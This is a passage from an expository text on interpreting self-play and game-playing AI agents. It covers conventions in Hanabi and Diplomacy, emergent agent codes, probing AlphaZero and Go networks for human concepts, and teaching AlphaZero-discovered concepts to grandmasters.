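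Researchers can also look for conventions directly. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) looks for situations in Hanabi where players do better than the literal content of the hints would predict. Blocking the agents' plays in one such situation lowered their score only slightly, partly because the plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking plays in several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the separate losses added up to only 0.77. Testing conventions one at a time would therefore understate how much the agents rely on them.

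Conventions can also clash without self-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game in which the language model Gemini 3 Pro hinted at two cards numbered 1, expecting its partner, GPT 5.2, to play the one that had received no earlier hint. GPT 5.2 followed a convention common among human players, that every hinted card will be playable, and chose the wrong one. Here, at least, the mismatch was visible in the models' written reasoning. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), all the agents receive the same written conventions before they write their Hanabi programs, which means that much of the explanation for how the programs play is available before any game starts.

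### Private codes

Agents that invent a whole language have even more freedom. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained two agents to exchange symbols that had no meaning at first. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style. The other had to find out two of these properties by asking two questions. Each property had four options, which made 64 possible objects.

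When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and sent a code for the whole object. For example, the pairs (14, 31) and (40, 1) both meant a filled red triangle. The agents were almost perfect on their training objects but succeeded only 25.6% of the time on new ones, because they had no agreed code for those.

The researchers then allowed three question symbols, enough for one per property, and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per value. The code was still hard to read because the second answer had no meaning without the first. It became readable only when they cut the answer symbols to four and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. After that, one question symbol always stood for colour, and the answer 1 to it always meant blue.

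The task and the reward were the same throughout, so cooperation alone doesn't determine whether a code is readable. Kottur and colleagues' agents had no discriminator to hide their signals from, as CycleGAN's networks did, but nothing in their training rewarded them for using symbols in a way that people would find natural.

Starting from human language doesn't remove the problem. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) first trained agents on 5,808 conversations in which people bargained over books, hats and balls, then had the agents practise with each other to get better deals. Updating both agents "led to divergence from human language", so the researchers kept one fixed and gave the other a round of supervised training after every four rounds of practice. They don't describe the drifted language. Even with these precautions, the trained agent became slightly worse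 at predicting what people would write, though this may be partly because it made different bargaining choices.

### Seven players and human habits

The full version of Diplomacy combines competition with conventions. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and they often have to cooperate for a while to make progress. An order to support another unit works only if it exactly matches that unit's order. Two allies may do equally well whichever one attacks and whichever one supports, but their choices have to be compatible. Bakhtin and colleagues studied the form without messages, where players can't discuss who will do which.

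"No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" describes DORA, an agent trained without human data to play seven-player Diplomacy, and compares it with SearchBot, which had learned from human games. If all seven players were equally good, each would score about 14.3%. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also scored below that level against each other, with 7.5% and 3.2% when one played against six copies of the other.

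These results suggest that each run settled on its own way of playing, so an explanation of one DORA's order may not apply to another DORA, even though both had the same rules, training method and goal. Supervised networks also differ between runs, but they share a target that people set.

An agent that starts from human play ends up with different habits. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent starting from networks that had learned from human games. It scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs.

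Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, keep an agent close to human play while it searches for good moves. Their method maximises

average reward − λ × KL(π, τ)

where π is the agent's policy and τ is a policy trained to imitate people. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets the price of departing. For two actions a and b, if the other players' behaviour stays fixed, the best policy satisfies

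log(π(a) / π(b)) = log(τ(a) / τ(b)) + (reward of a − reward of b) / λ

Suppose people choose a 10% of the time and b 90% of the time, but a earns 1 point more. With λ = 1, the agent chooses a 23% of the time. With λ = 0.25, it does so 86% of the time. Much like the loan score, the formula adds up reasons, with one term for what people usually do and one for what the action gains. The second term still depends on the other players, but the first gives people a familiar starting point.

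In Diplomacy, an agent penalized for departing from human play, with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. DORA predicted only 29.1% of those orders. With a much smaller λ, the agent scored about 5% higher than the same search without the penalty and also predicted human orders better, so staying near human play did not lower its score in that case. In chess, adding search to a human-imitation network raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated around 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%.

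A move that people often make is more likely to have a known purpose than one that works only against copies of the same agent. Still, predicting a human move doesn't explain it, and experts can't always explain their own moves.

### Why chess and Go are different

Chess and Go have two players with opposite interests who take turns and see the whole board. In such games, each position has a value under best play that doesn't depend on the opponent. In principle, we can find it by working backwards from finished games, choosing the best result for whichever side is to move. A move that leads to a forced win wins against everyone. Jacob and colleagues contrast these games with Diplomacy, where strong play probably requires a model of the other players.

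A chess move can be strong for reasons visible on the board, whoever the opponent is. Dependence on the opponent is therefore a much weaker reason to expect AlphaZero's moves to be hard to explain than it is for the moves of a poker or Hanabi agent.

Even in chess, how good a move is can depend on the opponent. Several moves may all lead to a draw under best play, and the best practical choice among them depends on which mistakes the opponent is likely to make. Nobody can calculate the true value of most chess positions, and AlphaZero's value network estimates only how well copies of AlphaZero would do from a position. If those copies share a blind spot, the estimate will reflect it. Opponents have found and used such blind spots to beat very strong Go programs.

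Researchers could check whether a move's success depends on the opponent by playing the position out against several strong programs that were trained differently. If the move does well against all of them, its explanation probably doesn't need to mention the opponent.

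## Human concepts inside self-play networks

If a chess move is strong for reasons visible on the board, a person could in principle learn those reasons. Learning them would be much easier if AlphaZero's network already represented positions in familiar terms, such as king safety or a threat to the queen. Its training did not guarantee this, because it used no human games and its loss function did not reward human-like play.

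### Training and scoring a probe

McGrath and colleagues tested the network for 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function and 116 they programmed themselves. Their own concepts are mostly specific patterns, such as a pinned knight or an isolated pawn. A program can calculate all 209 concepts from a position, so nobody had to label the 100,000 training positions by hand. The positions came from an archive of human games.

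A probe for a continuous concept multiplies each of a layer's activations by a weight and adds the results, like the loan classifier's score. For a yes-or-no concept, the logistic function turns that score into a probability. The chess network stays fixed while training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the weights' absolute values)

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe has to get by with a small share of the activations.

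The score for continuous concepts is r², which compares the probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average. Suppose a concept has the values −2, 0, 1 and 5 in four test positions, and the probe predicts −1, 0, 1 and 4. Its squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 1, would give 26, so r² is 1 − 2/26, or 0.92. For yes-or-no concepts, half the test positions have the concept, and the score is twice the accuracy minus 1. A probe that is right 80% of the time gets 0.6, and one that guesses at random gets about 0.

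An untrained network is an important control, along with the raw board and random targets. Even random layers turn the board into a longer list of numbers, which gives a probe more features to use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that probes can decode significant information from random features. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained separate probes on every layer at many stages of training, including the start. If a probe's score rises as the network trains, the rise must come from changes in the network, because the positions and the probe's training method stay the same.

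### What appeared in AlphaZero, and when

Scores for many concepts stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten of the twenty blocks and then levelled off. Probes for Stockfish's total evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 by the tenth block. Probes also accurately detected whether the player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent was threatening mate in one move.

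The concepts that the probes predicted poorly were disproportionately about pawns. One example is the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop. A few concepts scored close to zero in every layer throughout training. The probe's sparsity penalty may partly explain these results. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, so a pawn concept may depend on more activations than the penalty allows. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar problem with a hypothetical channel that marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. A sparse probe might use only the squares where queens are captured most often, and so miss information that the network represents.

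Scores for threats, material and imbalance (which compares the two sides' mix of pieces) peaked early in the network and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't decode. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it.

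McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's predictions of Stockfish's total evaluation were furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for the rest of an exchange because Stockfish's search continues until the exchange is over. The network may have to, since AlphaZero's search can stop partway through. These errors probably reflect this difference between the two programs rather than a failure to represent the position.

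McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value estimate from human concepts. Using only differences in piece counts, they got weights close to the piece values that beginners learn. Using broader concepts, they found that material mattered first, while king safety, mobility and threats became important later in training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, described a similar order before seeing the probe results, based on games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He judged that the network handled material better after 32,000 training steps than after 16,000, and king safety better after 64,000 than after 32,000.

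These concepts don't explain all of AlphaZero's choices. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs assigned one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two assigned the alternative more than 85%. The concepts developed consistently in the two runs that were probed, but chess knowledge evidently doesn't determine every preference.

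### Readable but unused

Suppose a layer has two activations, and both are 1 when the player can capture a queen and 0 otherwise. Later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second will predict perfectly whether the player can capture a queen, but changing that activation will never change the network's move. It would therefore be false to say that the network chose its move because of that activation.

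*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this kind of failure in real probes. Ordinary least-squares probes predicted their targets well, but their directions were unreliable evidence of what the network used, even in a toy transformer with exhaustive data. Probes with a penalty on large weights were mostly reliable when the researchers chose the penalty's strength by testing interventions. McGrath and colleagues used a different penalty and chose its strength by how well the probes predicted concepts, so their probes haven't passed an intervention test.

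A probe can also underestimate a concept's importance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers, a type of image network, that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations tied to the objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from these activations, but patching them no longer affected the answer. These networks didn't learn from self-play, so the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses isn't specific to that kind of training.

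Probes can also detect something that only correlates with the concept, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests more directly whether a network uses a property, by removing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the network's main task. Isolating one concept is hard in chess, because changing the position can change several concepts at once. If a threatened queen is shielding the king from attack, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids changing the board, but it may put the network in a state that no real position would produce. McGrath and colleagues discuss both problems and present their results as correlations.

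*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) takes another approach to Leela Chess Zero, calculating how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish 8's concept values. This connects concepts to moves rather than just to activations, but it still doesn't establish that a concept caused the choice of move.

### Testing concepts in play

Hex is a simpler game in which researchers can set up positions that test one concept at a time. Two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. One useful pattern is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and the pieces connect.

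In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used probes and behavioural tests to examine a strong AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board for nine concepts that people teach to new players. For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards with or without the pattern. As a control, they shuffled the cells in the same way on every board, which kept the information but destroyed the geometry. The difference in probe accuracy between the real and shuffled boards measures how much the trained network's representation helps the probe beyond what the probe can learn by itself.

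For the behavioural tests, the researchers built 100 boards for each concept. In the bridge positions, the agent would win if it filled the remaining cell of a threatened bridge and lose if it didn't. The researchers also tested dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which a player can make dead. The agent passed these tests if it avoided filling such cells while it played out the game.

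By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win. But it filled a dead or captured cell in about 25% of the tests that had them. The probes had found that the network represented these concepts too, although less clearly than the others. An explanation that assumed the agent always avoids these useless cells would have been wrong whenever it filled one.

The reward may explain why the agent plays in dead cells when a game is already decided. Hex has no draws and no bonus for winning quickly, so a wasted move doesn't change the reward once the result is certain. People teach beginners to avoid dead cells as a good habit, but the agent had no reason to learn to avoid them in decided games. Lovering and colleagues suggest this explanation but didn't test it, for example by adding a reward for shorter games.

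The agent improved on the behavioural tests before the probe scores rose. Tree search seems to have found the right replies first, and the network then learned them from the results. Examining only the network early in training would have missed a concept that the whole system could already use.

Lovering and colleagues didn't show that errors in the representation caused errors in play. In all the tests of helpful patterns, the opponent was about to complete a winning chain, so an agent that had only learned to interrupt such chains might pass many of the tests without recognising the individual patterns. The agent's results varied between concepts, though, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

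### Imitation and self-play in Go

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) made the most direct comparison between supervised learning and self-play in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They ran the same probes on a supervised network that learned to imitate moves from 228,000 Go games and on ELF OpenGo, an open-source system similar to AlphaGo Zero that learned from self-play.

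Tomlin and colleagues took their concepts from 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers had written about other people's games, covering 9,524 full-size games. They tested the 30 most common Go terms, with 60 ordinary words as controls. For each word, they trained a separate probe on every layer, including the raw board, to predict whether the comment on a position contained that word. They kept the score from the best layer.

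The score, called ROC AUC, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen position whose comment contains the word above a randomly chosen one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Go term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeating capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
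| Reading | Working out a coming sequence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one side | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | Excessively aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Up | Towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Average of all 30 terms | | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The self-play network scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, the same on four and lower on two. The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across terms. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board, including ladders, which are chases that can run across the board, and walls. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 for the imitation network and 0.98 for the self-play network. In both networks, probes read the patterns best from early layers and the terms best from later ones.

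This is good evidence that a network can represent human concepts without learning from human games. The imitation network scored slightly lower, even though it learned from the moves of people who use these terms. It should have scored higher if human games made a network much easier to interpret.

The two networks also differed in architecture, input and strength. The imitation network's input included information about ko and the number of liberties, or empty points next to a group of stones. ELF OpenGo's input included recent board positions instead. ELF OpenGo was far stronger, while the imitation network played at the level of a good amateur and often failed to handle ladders correctly. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the scores. If greater strength makes concepts easier to read and self-play makes them harder to read, the two effects could have cancelled out.

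The correlation of 0.97 is also less impressive than it sounds, because some words would be harder to predict from almost any representation of the board. Reviewers often don't mention an obvious threat, and a word like "up" has ordinary meanings as well as its meaning in Go. Both problems lower the two networks' scores in the same way. Even the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, probably because it often appears alongside certain Go concepts. Still, Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

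A fairer test would train the same architecture on the same input with both supervised learning and self-play, then compare versions of equal strength. The existing comparison provides no evidence that self-play makes Go concepts harder for probes to find, but it can't rule out a modest effect.

### Concepts that fade in supervised networks

Some human concepts become harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers, but self-play may not be the cause, because the same thing happens in a chess network trained without it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines this network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned from a strong chess engine's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of training as distilling a strong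 oracle into a transformer.

Lomasov and colleagues probed four of its 18 layers for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to 50–65% by layer 15 (guessing would give about 50%). The probes and concepts differ from those McGrath and colleagues used, so the size of the drop isn't comparable with AlphaZero's, but the result shows that concepts can fade without self-play. Self-play networks also don't always lose concepts in later layers. In Hex, probes of the final layers were the best at detecting patterns that could immediately decide the game.

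Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the probes worked in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The rules and most strategic ideas stay the same, but memorised openings are of little use. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept. When they trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% with their best method. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but their detailed results show falls of 1 to 12 percentage points.

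They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than understanding the concepts. This fits the fact that the network plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. But the probe itself may have failed to generalise, because it may have used features that accompany knight outposts in ordinary games but not in Chess960. Probes trained only on Chess960 often scored even lower, although with so few examples this may reflect the probes more than the network. In ordinary chess, a more flexible probe that used the whole sequence of activations scored 12 to 17 points lower than logistic regression on a single position in the sequence. The flexible probe had access to more information, so its low scores are poor evidence that the information was missing.

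A supervised network can also change where it processes a concept, even when its training and weights stay the same. Litman (2026) studied Maia-3 in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Maia-3 is a supervised model that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict moves from human games on Lichess, and it takes a player's rating as one of its inputs.

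Litman used ablation rather than probes. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares of the board. Litman switched off one head at a time and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed, then averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighted by the size of each head's effect. For example, if heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 0.6 and heads in layer 5 have a total effect of 0.3, the average is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3) / 0.9 = 3. If layer 5's effect doubles, the average rises to 3.5, although layer 2's effect is unchanged.

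When Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. For forks by other pieces, it moved about 0.5 layers deeper. One head in layer 2 kept contributing about the same amount, while the contributions of two deeper heads grew four- to eightfold for knight forks. The average also shifted deeper for moves without a tactical purpose, but by less than for knight forks.

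Changing only the skill setting in Maia-3 moves the computation to different layers. If a self-play network processes a concept in deeper layers than a weaker supervised network does, the difference in strength could be the reason.

### Concepts missing from the list

Researchers train each probe to predict a concept they have chosen, so probes can find only what researchers thought to test. McGrath and colleagues recognised this as a serious limit on their results. Their probes' scores levelled off halfway through AlphaZero's network, which means the later layers were either choosing moves or computing something the probes didn't cover. The team concludes that its concepts mainly describe the earlier layers.

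Using a list of human concepts doesn't weaken the evidence from successful probes, but it may make the network look more human than it is. Detecting 150 out of 200 human concepts, for example, wouldn't show how much of the network those concepts explain. The positions also came from human games, so the study could have missed ideas that matter mostly in positions people rarely reach. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* makes the related point that studying the system through human knowledge limits what researchers can discover about it.

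Network Dissection's list of labels has the same limit. The limit is probably more serious for a system that plays better than people, because some of its strength may come from patterns nobody has named.

McGrath and colleagues looked beyond their list by using non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes a layer's activations as sums of a smaller number of recurring patterns, called factors. They extracted 36 factors from each of the 20 blocks and displayed them on the chessboard. Some were easy to recognise. Several early factors showed the diagonal moves available to one side, and one in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square.

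Most factors in the later blocks remained unexplained. Some could represent chess ideas that people don't have, but there are also more ordinary explanations. The researchers might have used the wrong number of factors for those layers, or the activations might no longer correspond to the squares where the researchers displayed them. A factor could also combine several familiar concepts in a way that makes sense only with knowledge of the earlier layers.

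## Finding concepts that people do not have and teaching them

To train a probe for king safety, researchers need positions with known king-safety scores. If AlphaZero's later layers compute something that no chess player has ever described, nobody can write a program to score it, so there are no labels for training a probe. Even someone who found the right pattern of activations might not recognise what it represents, because the concept would have no name.

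Lisa Schut and colleagues developed a way round this problem in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They divide chess knowledge into what people and AlphaZero share, what only people have, and what only AlphaZero has. Probes for known concepts, like those of McGrath and colleagues, can find only the shared part. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that only AlphaZero has and teach them to strong players. Since such a concept has no name, they define it practically, as a unit of knowledge that contains no irrelevant information and helps another player or program with some task.

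Supervised training can also produce concepts that people have no names for. The chess transformer that Lomasov and colleagues studied learned from an engine's evaluations, and human concepts faded in its later layers too. Self-play could make unnamed concepts more common because the network doesn't learn from human games, but imitating a superhuman engine also does little to keep a network close to human patterns.

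### Comparing a good line with a worse one

AlphaZero's tree search explores many continuations and favours one. Schut and colleagues use this preference in place of labels. They compare the favoured line with another from the same search that had a lower value or fewer visits, and look for a pattern in the network's activations that separates the two.

The search might favour a line because it increases something, such as the activity of White's pieces, or avoids something, such as the loss of a piece. If both lines are equally good, the choice might be arbitrary, so the researchers discard pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

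For the remaining pairs, they run the positions from both lines through the network and record the activations in one layer. Let z⁺ₜ stand for the activations after t steps of the favoured line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t steps of the worse line. The concept is a vector v with one weight for each of the layer's d activations, and a program solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|
such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

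The product v · z is a weighted sum of the activations, like a probe's score. The inequalities require this score to be at least as high in the favoured line at every step. Minimising the absolute weights sets most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. For a plan that avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequalities. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, they use only every second position.

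The problem is convex, which means that any local minimum is also the global one, so standard software can solve it reliably. As written, though, v = 0 satisfies every inequality at no cost. A usable version needs a margin, for instance that the favoured line must score at least 1 higher. Suppose the layer has only three activations and the two lines look like this:

| | Favoured line | Worse line |
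|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| After step 2 | 3, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |

With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives the favoured line 1.5 and the worse line 0.5 after both steps. The other two activations don't help, because each is higher in the favoured line after one step and lower after the other.

Two lines can differ in many ways unrelated to the plan, so Schut and colleagues also compare the favoured line with worse lines that branch off from it later, up to five steps before its end. Each comparison adds inequalities, which makes v less likely to reflect noise or mix several concepts.

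Even so, finding a v isn't evidence of a concept. If a favoured line had 15 steps and worse lines branched off at 10 of them, v would have to satisfy at most 150 inequalities. A layer of AlphaZero's network can have more than 16,000 activations, so some choice of weights will nearly always satisfy them all, even if the lines differ only by accident. A direction that means "this position is good for me" would also separate most pairs. Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts with known labels, where it found good directions from little data, but they needed other tests for unlabelled concepts.

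### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

The researchers look for prototypes of a concept, which are other positions and lines that satisfy the same inequalities. They then show some of these to another AI agent that hasn't learned the concept, and keep the concept if this makes the agent improve faster on similar positions. The prototypes of a random direction should have nothing useful in common, so studying some of them wouldn't help with the rest.

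This filter removes accidental directions, but it works less well on the "good for me" direction. That direction's prototypes would all be examples of strong play, and a weaker agent could learn something from them without learning any particular concept. Teaching a person also differs from teaching an agent, because a person can study far fewer examples.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that are new to people by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They fed positions from both to AlphaZero's network and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions that a set of vectors covers. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have a rank of 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer, so that a shortage of positions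 wouldn't limit the rank.

Activations from AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than those from human games in layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, and in layer 23, which belongs to the part that proposes moves. The board inputs from AlphaZero's games had a lower rank than those from human games, so more varied positions don't seem to explain the difference. Schut and colleagues therefore searched for new concepts in these two layers.

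They also gave each concept a novelty score based on the same kind of comparison. Suppose a layer has three activations, and human games vary only in the first two while AlphaZero's games vary in all three. The vector (0, 0, 1) would count as new because it could not describe anything in the human games, but (1, 1, 0) would not.

A concept that passes this filter is missing from the human games, but grandmasters may still know it. They may consider it too slow, or seldom reach positions where it works. Rank is also a crude measure, because it counts a direction in full even if the games barely vary along it.

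In one prototype, Black's king on f8 is weak, and White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack it. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but they warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who knew only this label would not know when to move the queen to c1.

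Researchers can also find concepts in language models without labels by comparing pairs of inputs. The LessWrong post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* cites a 2022 study by Burns and colleagues, who used such pairs to find directions that correlate with whether a statement is true. Burns has argued that such methods should scale to superhuman systems. Other researchers have controlled a model's output by adding directions to its activations or subtracting them. This tests what a direction does inside a network more directly than teaching the direction's prototypes to another agent does.

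### A sparse autoencoder for pairs of plans

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem to find each concept. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) built on an earlier version of their work and tried to learn many concepts at once from Leela Chess Zero.

Poupart's sparse autoencoder takes the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position, from either the favoured line or a worse one. It divides its features into common features c, which should describe the starting position, and differentiating features d, which should describe the plan. In addition to the usual penalties for inaccurate reconstruction and for too many active features, training reduces

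sum of |c⁺ − c⁻| + sum of |d⁺ × d⁻|

where the plus and minus signs again mark the favoured and the worse line. The first sum is zero when the common features are identical for both lines. The second is zero when no differentiating feature is active for both. If d⁺ is (0.8, 0) and d⁻ is (0, 0.5), for example, the second sum is zero, but if they are (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.5), it is 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.31.

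This division worked only weakly. Poupart trained a probe to tell from the features whether a position came from a favoured line or a worse one. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the differentiating features and 0.537 with the common ones, which were supposed to ignore the difference. (Poupart writes that the common features did better, but the reported scores show the opposite.) Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. Some common features had also overfitted and worked almost like look-up tables for particular lines.

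Poupart hand-picked features to interpret by looking at the positions that activated them most. One seemed to relate to protection, such as a safe square for the king and the path to it, and another to threats by a rook. These are ordinary chess ideas, so they show that the method can find recognisable features without labels, but not that it can find new ones. The method has no equivalent of the teachability and novelty filters. Poupart suggests that people, perhaps with expert knowledge, may have to stay involved in interpreting the features, because an automatic interpreter could itself be a black box. Experts would still have difficulty recognising a concept they don't have.

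### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested their concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters, including former and current world champions. They chose such strong players partly because of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a "zone of proximal development", the range of things a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help. A world champion might understand the queen's retreat to c1 after a few examples, while a beginner would probably learn nothing from it.

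The players first tried to solve puzzles made from the concept prototypes, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried more puzzles. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four players did better after the teaching than before.

The players' comments showed that they appreciated AlphaZero's plans and suggested that they understood them. The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. If so, the players may have learned new situations in which to use ideas they already knew. Calling these "concepts that only the machine has" would then slightly overstate the difference, although knowing when to apply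 an idea is a large part of chess skill.

Four players is a very small sample, but the fact that all four improved is some evidence that the teaching worked. If the teaching had made no difference and the later puzzles were as hard as the earlier ones, each player would have had at most an even chance of improving, so the chance of all four improving would have been at most 1 in 16. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, though that chance is higher than researchers usually accept.

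Practice is harder to rule out, because no control group solved the same puzzles without the teaching. The players may have got used to the format, or noticed that the natural attacking move was often wrong. In the position with the queen, a player who had learned only to distrust the obvious rook capture would already be closer to the answer. That is a useful lesson about AlphaZero's style, but it could raise a player's score without teaching them the specific concept.

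A control group could study AlphaZero moves that are just as surprising but don't share a concept. If this group improved as much, a good selection of AlphaZero's games would have taught the players as much, and the search for directions in the network would have added little. Researchers could also test each player on a concept they hadn't studied. If those scores rose too, the players may have just learned to distrust obvious moves in general.

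Matching AlphaZero's move is also a limited measure of improvement, because a player who chose a different move of equal strength would get no credit. Players also know that there is something to find in a puzzle, but they get no such hint in a tournament game.

### What Go professionals picked up

Professional Go players have trained with self-play programs for years without anyone first extracting concepts from a network. Their games roughly show what people can learn just by studying a stronger system's moves and evaluations.

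In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026, using about 150 games for each four-year period. Strategic tension is high when many parts of the board depend on each other. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network, then placed extra stones at random and used the open-source program KataGo to predict how this changed who would control each part of the board. The more the predictions for two parts changed together, the stronger the link between them, and links between nearby parts were given more weight.

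The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. Two groups joined by a link of strength 0.4 have a tension of 0.4. If a third group has links of 0.4 to both of them, the tension rises to 0.8, because a move that affects one group now affects two others. For each period, the researchers averaged the tension at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

The total tension in professional Go games was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise in 2008 and peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It then settled above its earlier level. Since 2016, professionals have played with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a self-play program. Ordinary improvement probably doesn't explain this, because stronger human players tend to play with less tension. Beginners' games have the most, largely because beginners get into many small fights at close quarters.

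The timing is a problem for the claim that AI taught people to play this way. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. But no program beat a top professional until 2016, so it isn't clear why professionals would have copied weaker programs in 2008. Changes in how people trained, or in the mix of players and tournaments, could account for the early part of the rise. The peak after AlphaGo is better evidence of AI's influence, and it fits earlier research showing that professional openings changed fastest at about the same time. All of this evidence is observational, and no group of professionals went without AI for comparison.

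Cerioli and colleagues also found that, in balanced positions, people's error rates rose steadily through the late middlegame as fights accumulated, while error rates in a mixed set of computer tournament games stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do. This is roughly what we would expect if they had adopted some of the programs' choices but had not learned everything that makes those choices work.

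Cerioli and colleagues cite other studies that have linked exposure to AI in board games with better and more original moves, but also with players converging on fewer patterns. They warn that learners may passively copy a program's output and leave the reasoning to it.

### Playing the move and understanding it

A student can memorise a good opening move, play it for years and get better results without knowing why it is good. If the grandmasters found the right plans in positions they hadn't seen, they did more than memorise moves. But they may still have learned to recognise a type of position by feel, as strong players often do, without being able to give reasons.

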